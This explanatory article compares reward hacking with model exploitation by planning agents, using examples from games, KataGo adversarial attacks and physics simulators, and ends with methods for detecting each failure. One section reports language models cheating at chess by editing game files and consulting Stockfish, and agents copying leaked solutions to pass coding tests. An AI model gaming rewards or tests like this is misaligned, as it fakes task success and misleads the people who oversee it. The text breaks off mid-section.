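# Reward hacking by planning agents: learned simulators compared with exact ones

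## Planners, simulators and the errors an agent can exploit

Reward hacking occurs when an AI agent earns a high score on the reward its designers wrote down but does badly at the task they had in mind. When the reward is a written rule, researchers also call this specification gaming. In a well-known case from 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. They used the game's own score as the reward, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. The game also gives points for hitting targets along the course. As Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) recount in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of such cases, the agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, catching fire and hitting other boats, and scored 20 percent higher on average than human players.

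The CoastRunners agent learned by trial and error inside the game. Other agents plan by simulating several courses of action, comparing the simulated scores and acting on the best one. A planning agent can hack a reward just as the CoastRunners agent did. It can also go wrong when the reward is sound, because its simulator may be inaccurate. If the simulator predicts that a boat can pass through a sea wall, the plan with the highest score may be one that runs into the wall. *Model exploitation* is choosing behaviour because the simulator wrongly predicts that it will score well. Engineers can easily mistake one failure for the other because both combine a high score, real or simulated, with a poor result. But they need different repairs, and repairing one can expose the other.

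### States, actions, rewards and values

A simplified boat race can illustrate the standard terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains agents by reward. The *state* is everything about the race that affects what happens next: the boat's position, heading and speed, and which bonus targets are still standing. An *action* is one command to the rudder and throttle. The *transition rule* T, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The *reward* R is the number of points the agent receives for a step. A designer who wants the boat to finish might give ten points at the finish line and one point for each target on the way.

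The *return* is the sum of the rewards in a run. Most methods discount it by multiplying a reward t steps in the future by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Ten points at a finish line 20 steps away are worth about 1.2 now if γ = 0.9, and about 8.2 if γ = 0.99. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), is a rough measure of how far ahead rewards still matter. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

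A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. "Steer for the next buoy" is a policy. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in the tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the goal of learning as a policy that maximises

J(π) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ],

which is the discounted return averaged over the runs that the policy produces. A *value function* gives the same kind of average from a particular state onwards. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, stress the difference between reward, which measures one step, and value, which measures the long run. A boat ten metres short of the finish has a high value even if its last step earned nothing. Agents seldom know the true value function. They learn an estimate of it, and the estimate can be wrong.

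J depends on the dynamics as well as the reward. J(T, R) is the average return of a given plan or policy under dynamics T and reward function R.

The *intended reward*, R\*, measures what the designer wants achieved, and the *proxy reward*, R, is what the agent maximises. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) used this distinction in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments in which the agent sees R while a hidden "performance function", R\*, scores the same behaviour. One environment is a boat race on a five-by-five grid. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) uses the same race and specifies its rewards. The agent loses 1 point for every step and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of its arrow, while R\* measures net clockwise progress round the track. The agent can therefore step on and off a single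 arrow tile until time runs out, gaining 1 point with each pair of moves while its true return stays at zero. An agent trained only on the proxy reward learns to do this on its own.

The designers of a toy environment can write R\* as a line of code. Leike and colleagues point out that in real applications R\* exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer wants, and that neither the agent nor the designer can access it as a function.

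### Three ways to use a simulator

A *planner* is the part of an agent that compares possible courses of action by simulating them. A *rollout* is one simulated sequence of states and actions, and the *horizon* is the number of steps over which the planner counts rewards.

In **tree search**, the planner simulates several actions from the present state, then several more from each resulting state, building a tree of possible futures. The tree soon becomes too large to explore in full, because ten possible actions per step make ten billion branches at a depth of ten. MuZero, Google DeepMind's program for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, therefore uses a learned *policy prior*, a guess at good actions, to steer the search towards some branches, and a learned value function to score the states where the search stops. The agent then takes the action that the search favours.

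A planner can also **optimise a whole action sequence** at once, which suits robots and other systems whose commands are continuous quantities. A common technique is the cross-entropy method, and *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) sets it out step by step:

1. Draw N random action sequences, each as long as the horizon, from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution.
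2. Run each sequence through the simulator and score the result, for instance by how close the predicted final state comes to a goal.
3. Keep the K best sequences and discard the others.
4. Move the distribution to the average of those K sequences, reset its spread to match theirs, and draw again.

After a fixed number of rounds, the agent uses the centre of the distribution as its plan. Many agents carry out only the first action, observe the state they actually reach, and plan again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

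The last method is to **train a policy on simulated experience**. Rollouts in the simulator update the agent's policy much as real trials would. Dyna-Q, an early algorithm that Gammelli and colleagues describe, alternates between learning from real steps, refitting its model to those steps, and learning from extra steps that the model generates. *LaLa-World* (2026) gives a modern example of each method: MuZero for tree search, PlaNet for the cross-entropy method, and Dreamer for policies trained on "imagined" rollouts, which take place inside a learned model.

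The survey *World Models* (2026) distinguishes these methods mainly by whether optimisation happens when the agent acts or earlier, during training. This timing determines how long a simulator's errors affect the agent's behaviour. An agent that replans at every step starts each new simulation from the real state, so a false prediction can mislead it only briefly. If a policy is trained on a false prediction, the error affects every later decision until someone retrains the policy.

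Each of these procedures selects plans with high predicted scores, and a prediction can be high because the plan is good or because the simulator is wrong in the plan's favour. Step 3 of the cross-entropy method does not distinguish between these cases. If one sequence in a thousand triggers a fault that adds points, step 3 keeps that sequence and the next round samples more densely around it. Gammelli and colleagues argue that optimisers will exploit errors that raise predicted performance without raising real performance. A simulator that is accurate on average can therefore be badly wrong about the plan the optimiser selects.

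### Exact rules, physics engines and learned models

An *exact simulator* follows the same rules as the environment the agent will act in. Chess and Go programs have one, since a move that is legal in the search is also legal on the board and has the same effect.

Whether a simulator is exact depends on where the agent will be used, not on how realistic the simulator looks. Dharna and colleagues describe agents that learned to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine. The seekers discovered that they could stand on a box and "surf" it up to the hiders' shelter, because the agents could apply a force to themselves whether or not they touched the ground. The designers had not wanted this, but the game took place only in MuJoCo, so the simulator was exact for those agents and surfing won. A robot trained in MuJoCo to work in a real room would fail at once if it tried the same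 manoeuvre there.

For that robot, MuJoCo is a physics engine in the usual sense, a simulator that people wrote from physical laws and that only approximates the real world. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) state in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* that "there are no perfect simulators" and list where engines depart from reality. Most engines treat robot limbs as perfectly rigid, although real limbs bend and vibrate. They simplify contact between surfaces to keep the computation fast. They rarely model the battery, whose voltage drops under load and leaves the motors weaker than the simulation predicts. They also advance time in small steps, and the rounding errors add up over a long task. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can do well in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies and simulator-specific corner cases".

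A *learned model*, also called a dynamics model or world model, is a simulator fitted to recorded experience. In Gammelli and colleagues' basic recipe, a starting policy acts in the real environment, the agent records each state, action and next state, and a neural network is trained to predict the next state by minimizing squared error. *RENEW* (2026), a paper on repairing such models, writes the learned model as T̂, an approximation to the true dynamics T. Many learned models first compress camera images into a short list of numbers, then make predictions about that list.

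Physics engines and learned models both contain errors, but an engineer can find them more easily in a physics engine. Its simplifications are written in the code, and the engineer can correct a setting such as friction by measuring the real floor. A learned model's simplifications are not written down anywhere. The model tends to be wrong in situations that were rare in its training data, and a planner searching for unusually high scores will tend to steer into those situations.

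### Splitting the gap between predicted and intended reward

Suppose a planner has chosen a plan. It predicts the return J(T̂, R), computed with the simulated dynamics and the proxy reward. The designer cares about J(T, R\*), the intended reward that the plan earns in reality. Adding and subtracting J(T, R), the proxy reward that the plan earns in reality, splits the difference in two:

J(T̂, R) − J(T, R\*) = [ J(T̂, R) − J(T, R) ] + [ J(T, R) − J(T, R\*) ]

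The first bracket, the *model bracket*, holds the reward fixed and changes the dynamics. It measures how much the simulator overrates the plan. If the plan was chosen because of that overrating, the bracket is the size of the model exploitation. In an exact simulator, T̂ equals T, so the model bracket is zero. The second bracket, the *reward bracket*, holds the dynamics fixed and changes the reward. It measures how much the written reward overrates what the plan really does, which is the size of the reward hack. The simulator's dynamics do not appear in it.

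Suppose the boat has three plans. Plan A finishes the course. Plan B circles for bonus points. Plan C goes straight through a wall that the learned model predicts is open water.

| | A: finish | B: circle | C: cross the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended reward in reality, J(T, R\*) | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Proxy reward in reality, J(T, R) | 10 | 15 | 0 |
| Proxy reward in the learned model, J(T̂, R) | 9 | 14 | 20 |
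| Model bracket | −1 | −1 | 20 |
| Reward bracket | 0 | 13 | 0 |

A planner with the exact rules compares 10, 15 and 0 and picks B. It earns the 15 it predicted, but the designer gets 2. A planner with the learned model compares 9, 14 and 20 and picks C. The boat hits the wall and earns nothing by either measure.

The learned model underestimates plans A and B by only one point each, and an engineer who tested it on ordinary driving would pass it. But the planner picks the plan with the highest of the three predicted scores, which is C, where the model makes its one large error. A non-zero model bracket does not always amount to exploitation. A simple check is to replace the chosen plan's predicted score with its true score and see whether the plan would still have won. Plan C's score drops from 20 to 0 and it no longer wins, so the planner chose it because of the false prediction.

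After the agent hits the wall, the training algorithm refits the model using the recorded result, and the prediction for C falls to about 0. The planner now compares 9, 14 and 0 and picks B, so repairing the model has brought the reward hack back. The hack was available before the repair, but the planner chose C because the model wrongly predicted a higher reward for it. The repair looks like a great success to the designer because the measured reward has risen from 0 to 15, but the intended reward has risen only from 0 to 2.

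Fixing the reward first does not solve the problem either. Suppose the designer removes the bonus points, so that R equals R\* and circling is worth only 2. If the 20 points predicted for C came from reaching the finish by a shortcut, the learned-model planner still heads for the wall. The boat follows plan A only after the designer fixes both the reward and the learned model.

The sum could instead use J(T̂, R\*) as its middle term, the intended reward that the plan would earn in the simulated world. The arithmetic works just as well, but nobody can measure this term because it requires R\* in a world that does not exist. J(T, R) is easier to obtain, since someone can run the plan and read the score.

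The equation has two limits. It subtracts intended reward from proxy reward, which makes sense only if both are in the same units, as they are for the boat. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) avoids the difficulty by defining both failures through reversed rankings of policies. The equation also assumes that the planner computes J(T̂, R) correctly. A planner with a short horizon simulates some steps and lets a learned value function stand for the rest, and if that estimate is wrong the planner's score for a plan differs from J(T̂, R) before either bracket comes into play. This can happen with exact rules: a Go program that knows every rule can still misjudge a position. (A reward that the agent predicts, instead of reading it off, brings in an error of its own.)

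### What measured reward can reveal

A reward hack obtains its proxy reward in the real environment, but a model exploit does not. An engineer can therefore measure the model bracket by running the plan and subtracting the actual return from the return the planner predicted.

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) reports a real case. An agent trained entirely inside a learned model of the video game Doom, where it had to dodge fireballs and earned one point for each time step it survived, up to 2,100. With the model at its least random setting, the agent survived an average of 2,086 steps in the model but 193 in the actual game, fewer than the 210 survived by an agent that pressed buttons at random. The difference of 1,893 points between the model and the game is obvious to anyone who sees both scores.

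Not all of that gap is exploitation in the strict sense. At that setting the model's monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so every policy looked excellent. In earlier runs, a policy had exploited the model by finding particular movements that triggered false predictions, in which the monsters often held their fire and fireballs fizzled out as they formed. The measurement detects both a simulator that overestimates every policy and one that overestimates the chosen policy, and telling them apart requires looking at the agent's behaviour.

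Measured reward cannot reveal the CoastRunners boat's reward hack. The boat really did score higher than human players, so a reward log would have shown training going unusually well. Detecting a reward hack requires information from outside R. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers to record real task metrics separately from the training reward. In one of its examples, a drone earns reward for radio coverage and hovers near its users while its battery runs dangerously low. The coverage reward looks fine, and only a separate record of the battery level reveals the problem. For the boat, a log of finishing times would be enough. These metrics are also proxies, but the agent is not maximising them.

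Further experience also affects the two failures differently. An agent that tries plan C and keeps learning will crash, but then correct itself. Repeating plan B entrenches the hack, because every lap confirms that circling earns reward, and refitting the model to those laps raises its prediction from 14 towards 15. The agent can correct itself only if it can try things. In offline reinforcement learning, the subject of the tutorial by Levine and colleagues, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and doesn't act until training ends, so the first real test of plan C comes at deployment. With a physical robot, that test can endanger the machine and the people near it, as Aljalbout and colleagues warn.

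An agent can use a learned model without a large gap between predicted and actual returns. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, trained a policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, on short rollouts from a learned model. They found, to their surprise, that the policy's returns in the model and in the real environment were highly correlated. Rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual return on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. It attributes this to a short horizon and replanning at every step. These results show that exploitation is avoidable, but each covers a single simulated task, so they don't show how often engineers avoid it.

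### Other names for the same failures

The literature does not use these terms consistently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* reports no single origin for the term "model exploitation". Researchers had long written of "model bias" and of policies "exploiting" uncertain regions, but the phrase itself became common only after the papers by Ha and Schmidhuber and by Janner and colleagues. Roboticists describe much the same thing as part of the "reality gap" or "sim-to-real gap".

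Their measures do not always match the model bracket. Aljalbout and colleagues define a policy's performance gap as the absolute difference between its return in simulation and its return in reality. This discards the sign, which matters when looking for exploitation. At one of the noisier settings in Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment, the agent scored 918 in the model and 1,092 in the game. The model understated the agent's score, and the agent gained nothing from the model's errors.

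Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, divide the gap into observation, action, transition and reward. The first three cover errors in what the agent sees, what its commands do and what happens next, and all fall in the model bracket. The reward gap falls in both brackets. It includes rewards that leave out part of the real objective, and also rewards that come out differently because an action arrived late, which is a fault in the simulated dynamics. *Physical AI* (2026) follows the two brackets more nearly, separating a dynamics gap from an objective gap, in which a simulated success is not a real one. For example, the success test may credit a robot for pushing a part in to the right depth although the part would not hold in a real fixture. The paper advises finding out which gap is present before changing anything. Fixing an objective gap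 means checking the success test against physical outcomes and then rewriting it, because a better simulation of friction would leave the faulty test in place.

Some authors use "reward hacking" for all of these errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists simulator bugs as a separate fault with a separate test, yet its examples of reward hacking include an agent that picks untried actions because a learned value estimate wrongly rates them highly. Dharna and colleagues put the CoastRunners boat, the box-surfing seekers and the Doom agent in one chapter on reward hacking. They separate flawed objectives from flawed environments, but they classify some cases by how they were fixed. For example, agents playing the battle game StarCraft II learned to leave the area in which they had control, so that the game's competent built-in computer player took over and won for them. The researchers stopped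 this by changing the boundary of the environment, so the case counts as an exploited environment, but Dharna and colleagues write that it would have counted as a hacked reward if the researchers had penalised the agents for leaving. Under the two-bracket accounting, the repair does not affect the classification. The agents trained and played in the same game and the wins were real, so the fault lay in rewarding wins that the agents had not earned.

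## Checking an agent that plans with the exact rules

An agent that plans with the exact rules never mispredicts what a move will do, so its model bracket is always zero. It can still pursue the wrong score, or misjudge the position where its search stops. And if it runs on a computer that lets it do more than make moves in the game, the rules of the game no longer cover all of its options. (Search can also simply be inefficient: breadth-first search can do badly even with a perfect simulator.)

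### When the score rewards the wrong thing

Better planning cannot repair a bad reward, as the CoastRunners boat illustrates. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the game awards nothing for progress along the course itself, and the circling agent scored more than a boat can by completing the course normally. If a planner had an exact copy of the game and the same score to maximise, a weak one might never discover the lagoon where the agent circled and would finish the race, but a strong one would circle because that scores more.

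Programming errors can have the same effect as badly placed targets. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents for eight Atari games with an evolution strategy, which resembles the cross-entropy method but searches over policies instead of action sequences. They started with a neural network of about 1.7 million weights. In each cycle, they added random noise to the network to make 798 variants, had each variant play one game, and moved the network towards a weighted average of the 50 best scorers. The method compares policies by running them in the same program that will later score them, so the program serves as an exact simulator even though the method builds no search tree.

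In Q\*bert, where the player hops between platforms and avoids enemies, the method found two ways to score without advancing through the game. One agent waited until an enemy was beside it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but the points for the kill earned it a new one, and it kept repeating the trick. Another agent finished the first level and then jumped around seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the second level, but the platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million points before the time limit. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why. For comparison, the best run of a rival evolution strategy averaged 12,775 points.

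The first trick probably uses the rules as Q\*bert's programmers meant them, and the second is a bug. The distinction makes no difference to a planner, because the program really awards the points in both cases. A bug in the program that the agent will play is part of the true dynamics T. If someone rewrote the game from its manual and left the bug out, the clean version would be the inexact simulator. (A bug in a physics engine is different, because a real robot cannot reproduce it.)

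The bug gives reward whenever the agent recreates the conditions that trigger it, but the trained policy could not always do so. It scored low in 22 of 30 test games, which used the same network but different starting conditions. A planner with the exact program could do better because it could search for the trigger from whatever state it was in. More search makes it more likely to find the trigger. If one random rollout in 10,000 triggers a bug, 100 rollouts will find it about 1 percent of the time, 10,000 rollouts 63 percent of the time, and 100,000 rollouts almost always. An exact simulator gives the planner no reason to discard a rollout that finds the bug.

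OpenAI proposed learning from human demonstrations, adding human feedback on the agent's behaviour, or inferring a sensible reward from many similar games. All of these correctly address this fault by changing the reward, not the simulator. But they can also fail. For example, an agent that has learned from racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might apply the same penalty where leaving the road is dangerous.

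### When the value function is wrong

A planner that stops simulating after H steps relies on its value function for the rest:

predicted score = Σ_{t<H} γ^t R(s_t, a_t) + γ^H V̂(s_H)

Here V is the return that the agent will actually earn from s_H onwards, and V̂ is the learned estimate of it. With an exact simulator, the only error in a plan's score is γ^H [ V̂(s_H) − V(s_H) ]. In Go, the reward comes only when the game ends, so unless the search gets that far, a plan's score is just the network's estimate of the positions where the search stopped.

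In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by playing itself, and its tree search uses a policy prior and an estimate of the chance of winning, both from its network. It is rewarded for winning the game, as its designers intend, so the reward bracket is also zero.

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The researchers allowed themselves to feed positions to KataGo's network and read the outputs, but not to use its internal weights. The training worked as follows:

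1. The adversary started from random weights and played all its games against the fixed KataGo, learning only from its own moves.
2. When its tree search needed a reply from KataGo, it took the reply from KataGo's network. In ordinary self-play, a program fills in the opponent's moves from its own network.
3. It faced early, weaker versions of KataGo first, and moved on to a stronger one once it was winning often enough. Later stages let KataGo search more.

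The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. It tricked KataGo into passing too early. Two passes in a row end a game of Go, and the scoring rules gave KataGo no credit for areas where the adversary still had stray stones. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a move could still affect the result, and this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games against the patched program.

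Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the patched program, using about 14 percent as much compute as KataGo's training, and got a stronger attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 *visits* per move (a visit is one pass of the search, which usually adds one position to the tree). They estimate that KataGo at that setting is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it.

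More search helped KataGo, but slowly. The adversary won 82 percent of games at one million visits and 72 percent at ten million, where a single move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer. Each figure comes from only 50 games, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The fall from 97 percent is too large to be explained that way.

KataGo's search applied the rules correctly. The ring cannot be saved, and a search that followed the right moves far enough would reach the capture. But the network guides which moves the search explores, and it misjudges the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often did not detect the loss until one move before the capture. Until the search reaches the capture, the network keeps giving it the same wrong estimate for the positions it explores. The rules also don't determine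 which move the opponent will choose. KataGo's search models the opponent as playing like KataGo, but the adversary's play is unlike that of any strong player.

An expert Go player on the team learned the method from game records and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The weakness therefore does not depend on one unusual sequence of moves.

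### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting 0.08 percent of the program's self-play games from positions with the ring attack already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning. It lost all 50 games against a version from May 2023 that used only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new versions, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different form of the same attack.

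Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they trained a new Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. They did this because KataGo uses a convolutional network, which works outwards from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local test for whether a group of stones is safe, and that the test might fail on large groups.

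All of these defences failed against newly trained adversaries. The table gives the results. The result at 65,536 visits comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article on the same experiments.

| Defender | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | First ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| | | 1 million | 82% | |
| | | 10 million | 72% | |
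| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| | | 100,000 | 17.5% | |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| | | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defence | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
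| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% | |
| | | 4,096 | 4% | |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

After nine rounds, KataGo defeated all the earlier adversaries it had trained against, but the separately trained adversary beat it at 512 visits using less than 5 percent of KataGo's training compute. The rings differ in size, place and the stones inside them. Human players find these differences subtle and can defend against one ring about as easily as another.

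The gift attack uses a different weakness. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the capture. KataGo makes this mistake even though its simulator contains the rule and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

The transformer result makes it unlikely that the convolutional network causes the weakness. The original ring adversary won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits without any training against it. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a program that plays only itself may never learn to judge these rings. KataGo's developer pointed out in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the attack on the transformer and the separately trained attack on the nine-round program both still target ring-shaped groups. So these defences did not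 fully fix even this known weakness.

Tseng and colleagues think that defending against a large enough collection of attacks might yet make a Go program secure, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute. They also suggest training against a population of varied opponents. The newest KataGo network they tested dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not hold for later versions.

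### When the agent can reach outside the game

A chess program that searches over legal moves has exact rules for everything it can do, unlike a language model that plays chess through a computer's command line. In a study from early 2025, Palisade Research told several models to beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, and gave them a command line for entering their moves. Morris (2025) reported in *Sore loser* that many of them cheated by using Stockfish to choose their moves or overwriting the game's files. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 were quick to do this, and some other models did it when prompted.

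No legal chess move edits a file, so a planner confined to the rules of chess could never plan to edit one. The simulator here leaves out an option that exists, whereas a learned model that predicts open water where there is a wall adds an option that doesn't. The file tampering is a reward hack because the proxy reward counts a recorded win, while the intended reward is for winning at chess. But an engineer who searched the chess tree for possible hacks would not find it.

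Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, considered the chess game a toy setting and tested models in eight others, including coding, customer service and sales. Every leading model they tried gamed the task at least sometimes in most of these settings. They also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In each pair, the model with this training gamed tasks more often, with increases ranging from 32 to 170 percent.

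Environments that execute real code offer many openings of this kind. In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 27 billion parameters to repair software, operate a terminal, do office work and build new software features. In CodeWorld, their environment for building features, a set of tests checks the agent's code. Some agents found a finished version of the code elsewhere on the machine, for example in a folder of build files, and copied it. In one early run, agents exploited leaked answers in 12.33 percent of all CodeWorld attempts and in 42.84 percent of the attempts that earned a reward. Zhang and colleagues removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files against tampering.

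These agents train in the real environment and do not plan in a simulator, so there was no false prediction to exploit. Copying worked because the finished code was on the machine. A customer who asks for a new feature usually has no finished version for the agent to find, so a copying habit that earns reward in training could be useless to that customer.

### Checks for an exact simulator

To check the reward, an engineer should watch the runs that score highest, because a hack may not show up in averages or random samples. In the Q\*bert tests, only 8 of the 30 games exploited the bug, so someone who watched three at random would have missed it 38 percent of the time. Sorting the games by score reveals it immediately. An exact simulator makes this check easy, because the engineer can replay the best run step by step. The engineer can also let the planner search for much longer than it will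 in use, to see what it finds. Working out in advance how much the intended behaviour could score also helps. For example, a CoastRunners score above the maximum for a completed race needs an explanation.

Reading the top runs can catch problems like one that Zhang and colleagues describe from training. A language model helped grade the agent's work on office tasks. One attempt received the full reward of 1.0 although the system had rejected 90 malformed tool calls in 144 turns. Two training steps later, such rejections occurred in all 256 office attempts, and the reward collapsed soon afterwards. Small penalties for each error and tighter length limits did not fix the problem for long. Training became stable only after Zhang and colleagues ended each attempt at the first malformed call and gave it no reward.

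Engineers can also check an agent by planting a fault. In the coding tasks that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues set, one of the tests expects a wrong answer. A correct program fails that test, so a program that passes every test has gamed them. Letting the models decline to submit anything made gaming rarer but did not end it.

Ordinary use is a poor test of a value function. Enthusiasts and professionals had played KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. The engineer has to look for bad estimates deliberately. Exact rules make them easy to confirm, because the engineer can play on from a position to the end and compare the result with the estimate. In a game, a trained adversary can search for bad estimates. In a task without an opponent, an optimiser can search for reachable states where the estimate most exceeds the return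 the agent goes on to earn.

After each repair, the engineer should train a new attack. The May 2023 version of KataGo won every game in one test against the old adversary but lost nearly half its games to the retrained one. Wang and colleagues also checked that their adversary lost to weak human players. This check matters because an adversary that wins simply by being better at Go reveals no particular blind spot.

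Running the same agent with different amounts of search helps an engineer tell a bad reward from a bad value function, provided they record both the proxy and the intended result. More search tends to improve both if the value function is bad, as it did for KataGo. With a bad reward, more search can raise the proxy while the intended result falls, as when a planner in the boat race searches far enough ahead to find circling.

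Testing at a single search budget can mislead. The separately trained attack on the nine-round KataGo won 81 percent of games at 512 visits and 4 percent at 4,096. Testing this attack only at 4,096 visits would have made the program look nearly secure, although the adversary from the ninth round still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits. Tests should cover the search budget the agent will have when deployed, and lower budgets if it may have to act quickly.

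For language models, the nearest equivalent is the amount of reasoning before an answer. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six models at low and high reasoning settings. All six gamed their tasks more often at the high setting, but for three of them the error bars overlapped, and every model had at least one task where more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot of it. Longer reasoning may help a model find an exploit, but it also gives the model more opportunity to reconsider, so the trend is harder to interpret than KataGo's.

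## Checking an agent trained in a physics engine

A computer applies the rules of a physics engine as exactly as it applies the rules of Go, but some of the engine's rules do not match the real world. A robot's policy can therefore do well in the engine and badly in the real world. Its reward and value function can fail in the same ways as a Go program's, and, unlike in Go, the model bracket (simulated return minus real return) is not zero.

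### Where the errors are

Contact between objects is one of the hardest things to simulate. Real materials deform under pressure, and two surfaces can switch between sticking, slipping and separating. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that physics engines simplify contact to forces at single points, or to imaginary springs between the objects, which can produce forces that would not occur between real objects. The engine also needs values for friction and mass, some of which are hard to measure, and friction changes as parts wear.

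Most simulators also assume that a motor delivers the commanded torque at once and in exact proportion. Real motors lag, and slack in the gears can prevent a small command from having any effect. The motor's electronics add a delay of hundreds of microseconds, and messages between the robot's computers can arrive late or not at all.

Advancing time in steps can also create energy. For example, the energy of a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring should stay constant. Euler's method, the simplest way to simulate the weight, keeps the speed and force at their starting values throughout each step. This multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)² at every step, where ω is the rate of oscillation in radians per second and h is the length of the step in seconds. If ωh is 0.01, the energy grows by about 1 percent in 100 steps. If the weight oscillates ten times faster, the energy grows by 170 percent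 over the same 100 steps.

An optimiser tends to discard plans that lose energy to such errors and to keep those that gain it.

### Exploits found by digital evolution

Digital evolution keeps a population of candidate designs, copies the ones that score best, makes random changes to the copies and repeats. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers whose programs surprised them, and several involve faulty physics.

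In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. His simulator used Euler's method, which worked well for ordinary movement, but some of the swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, which created energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. When Sims selected for jumping, creatures evolved to knock two of their own corners together in a way that triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air.

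Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a simulator that saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells, and the time steps became so long that the lowest cells could sink into the ground before the engine detected a collision. The engine then pushed the cells out, which made the robots vibrate across the floor. The researchers raised the minimum robot size, added damping at the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

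Robert Feldt's case from 1997 would have been the most dangerous to build. He was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier by controlling the pressure on two drums attached to a cable. He expected the problem to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They braked so hard that the force value became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero. The simulator therefore recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and gave a perfect score.

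Feldt's software was meant for real aircraft, so its behavior in the simulator is model exploitation. Sims's creatures, like the box-surfing seekers, existed only in simulation, so their twitching was a reward hack.

A better engine would not have fixed all of Sims's problems. He scored his walking creatures by their average speed over the ground in ten seconds, and they evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. Real towers would fall over too, so Sims had to change the test, giving each creature time to settle before he started measuring.

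After one fault is repaired, the optimiser may exploit another. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, calculating the energies with the physicists' own model. The program put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists patched the model to forbid this, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

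### Adding noise

Many of these exploits depend on precise timing or position, so one defence is to make the simulator less predictable. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested this in *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995) with Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot. They built a simulation from equations fitted to measurements of the robot's motors and sensors, and evolved neural networks to control the robot in two tasks, avoiding obstacles and driving towards a lamp.

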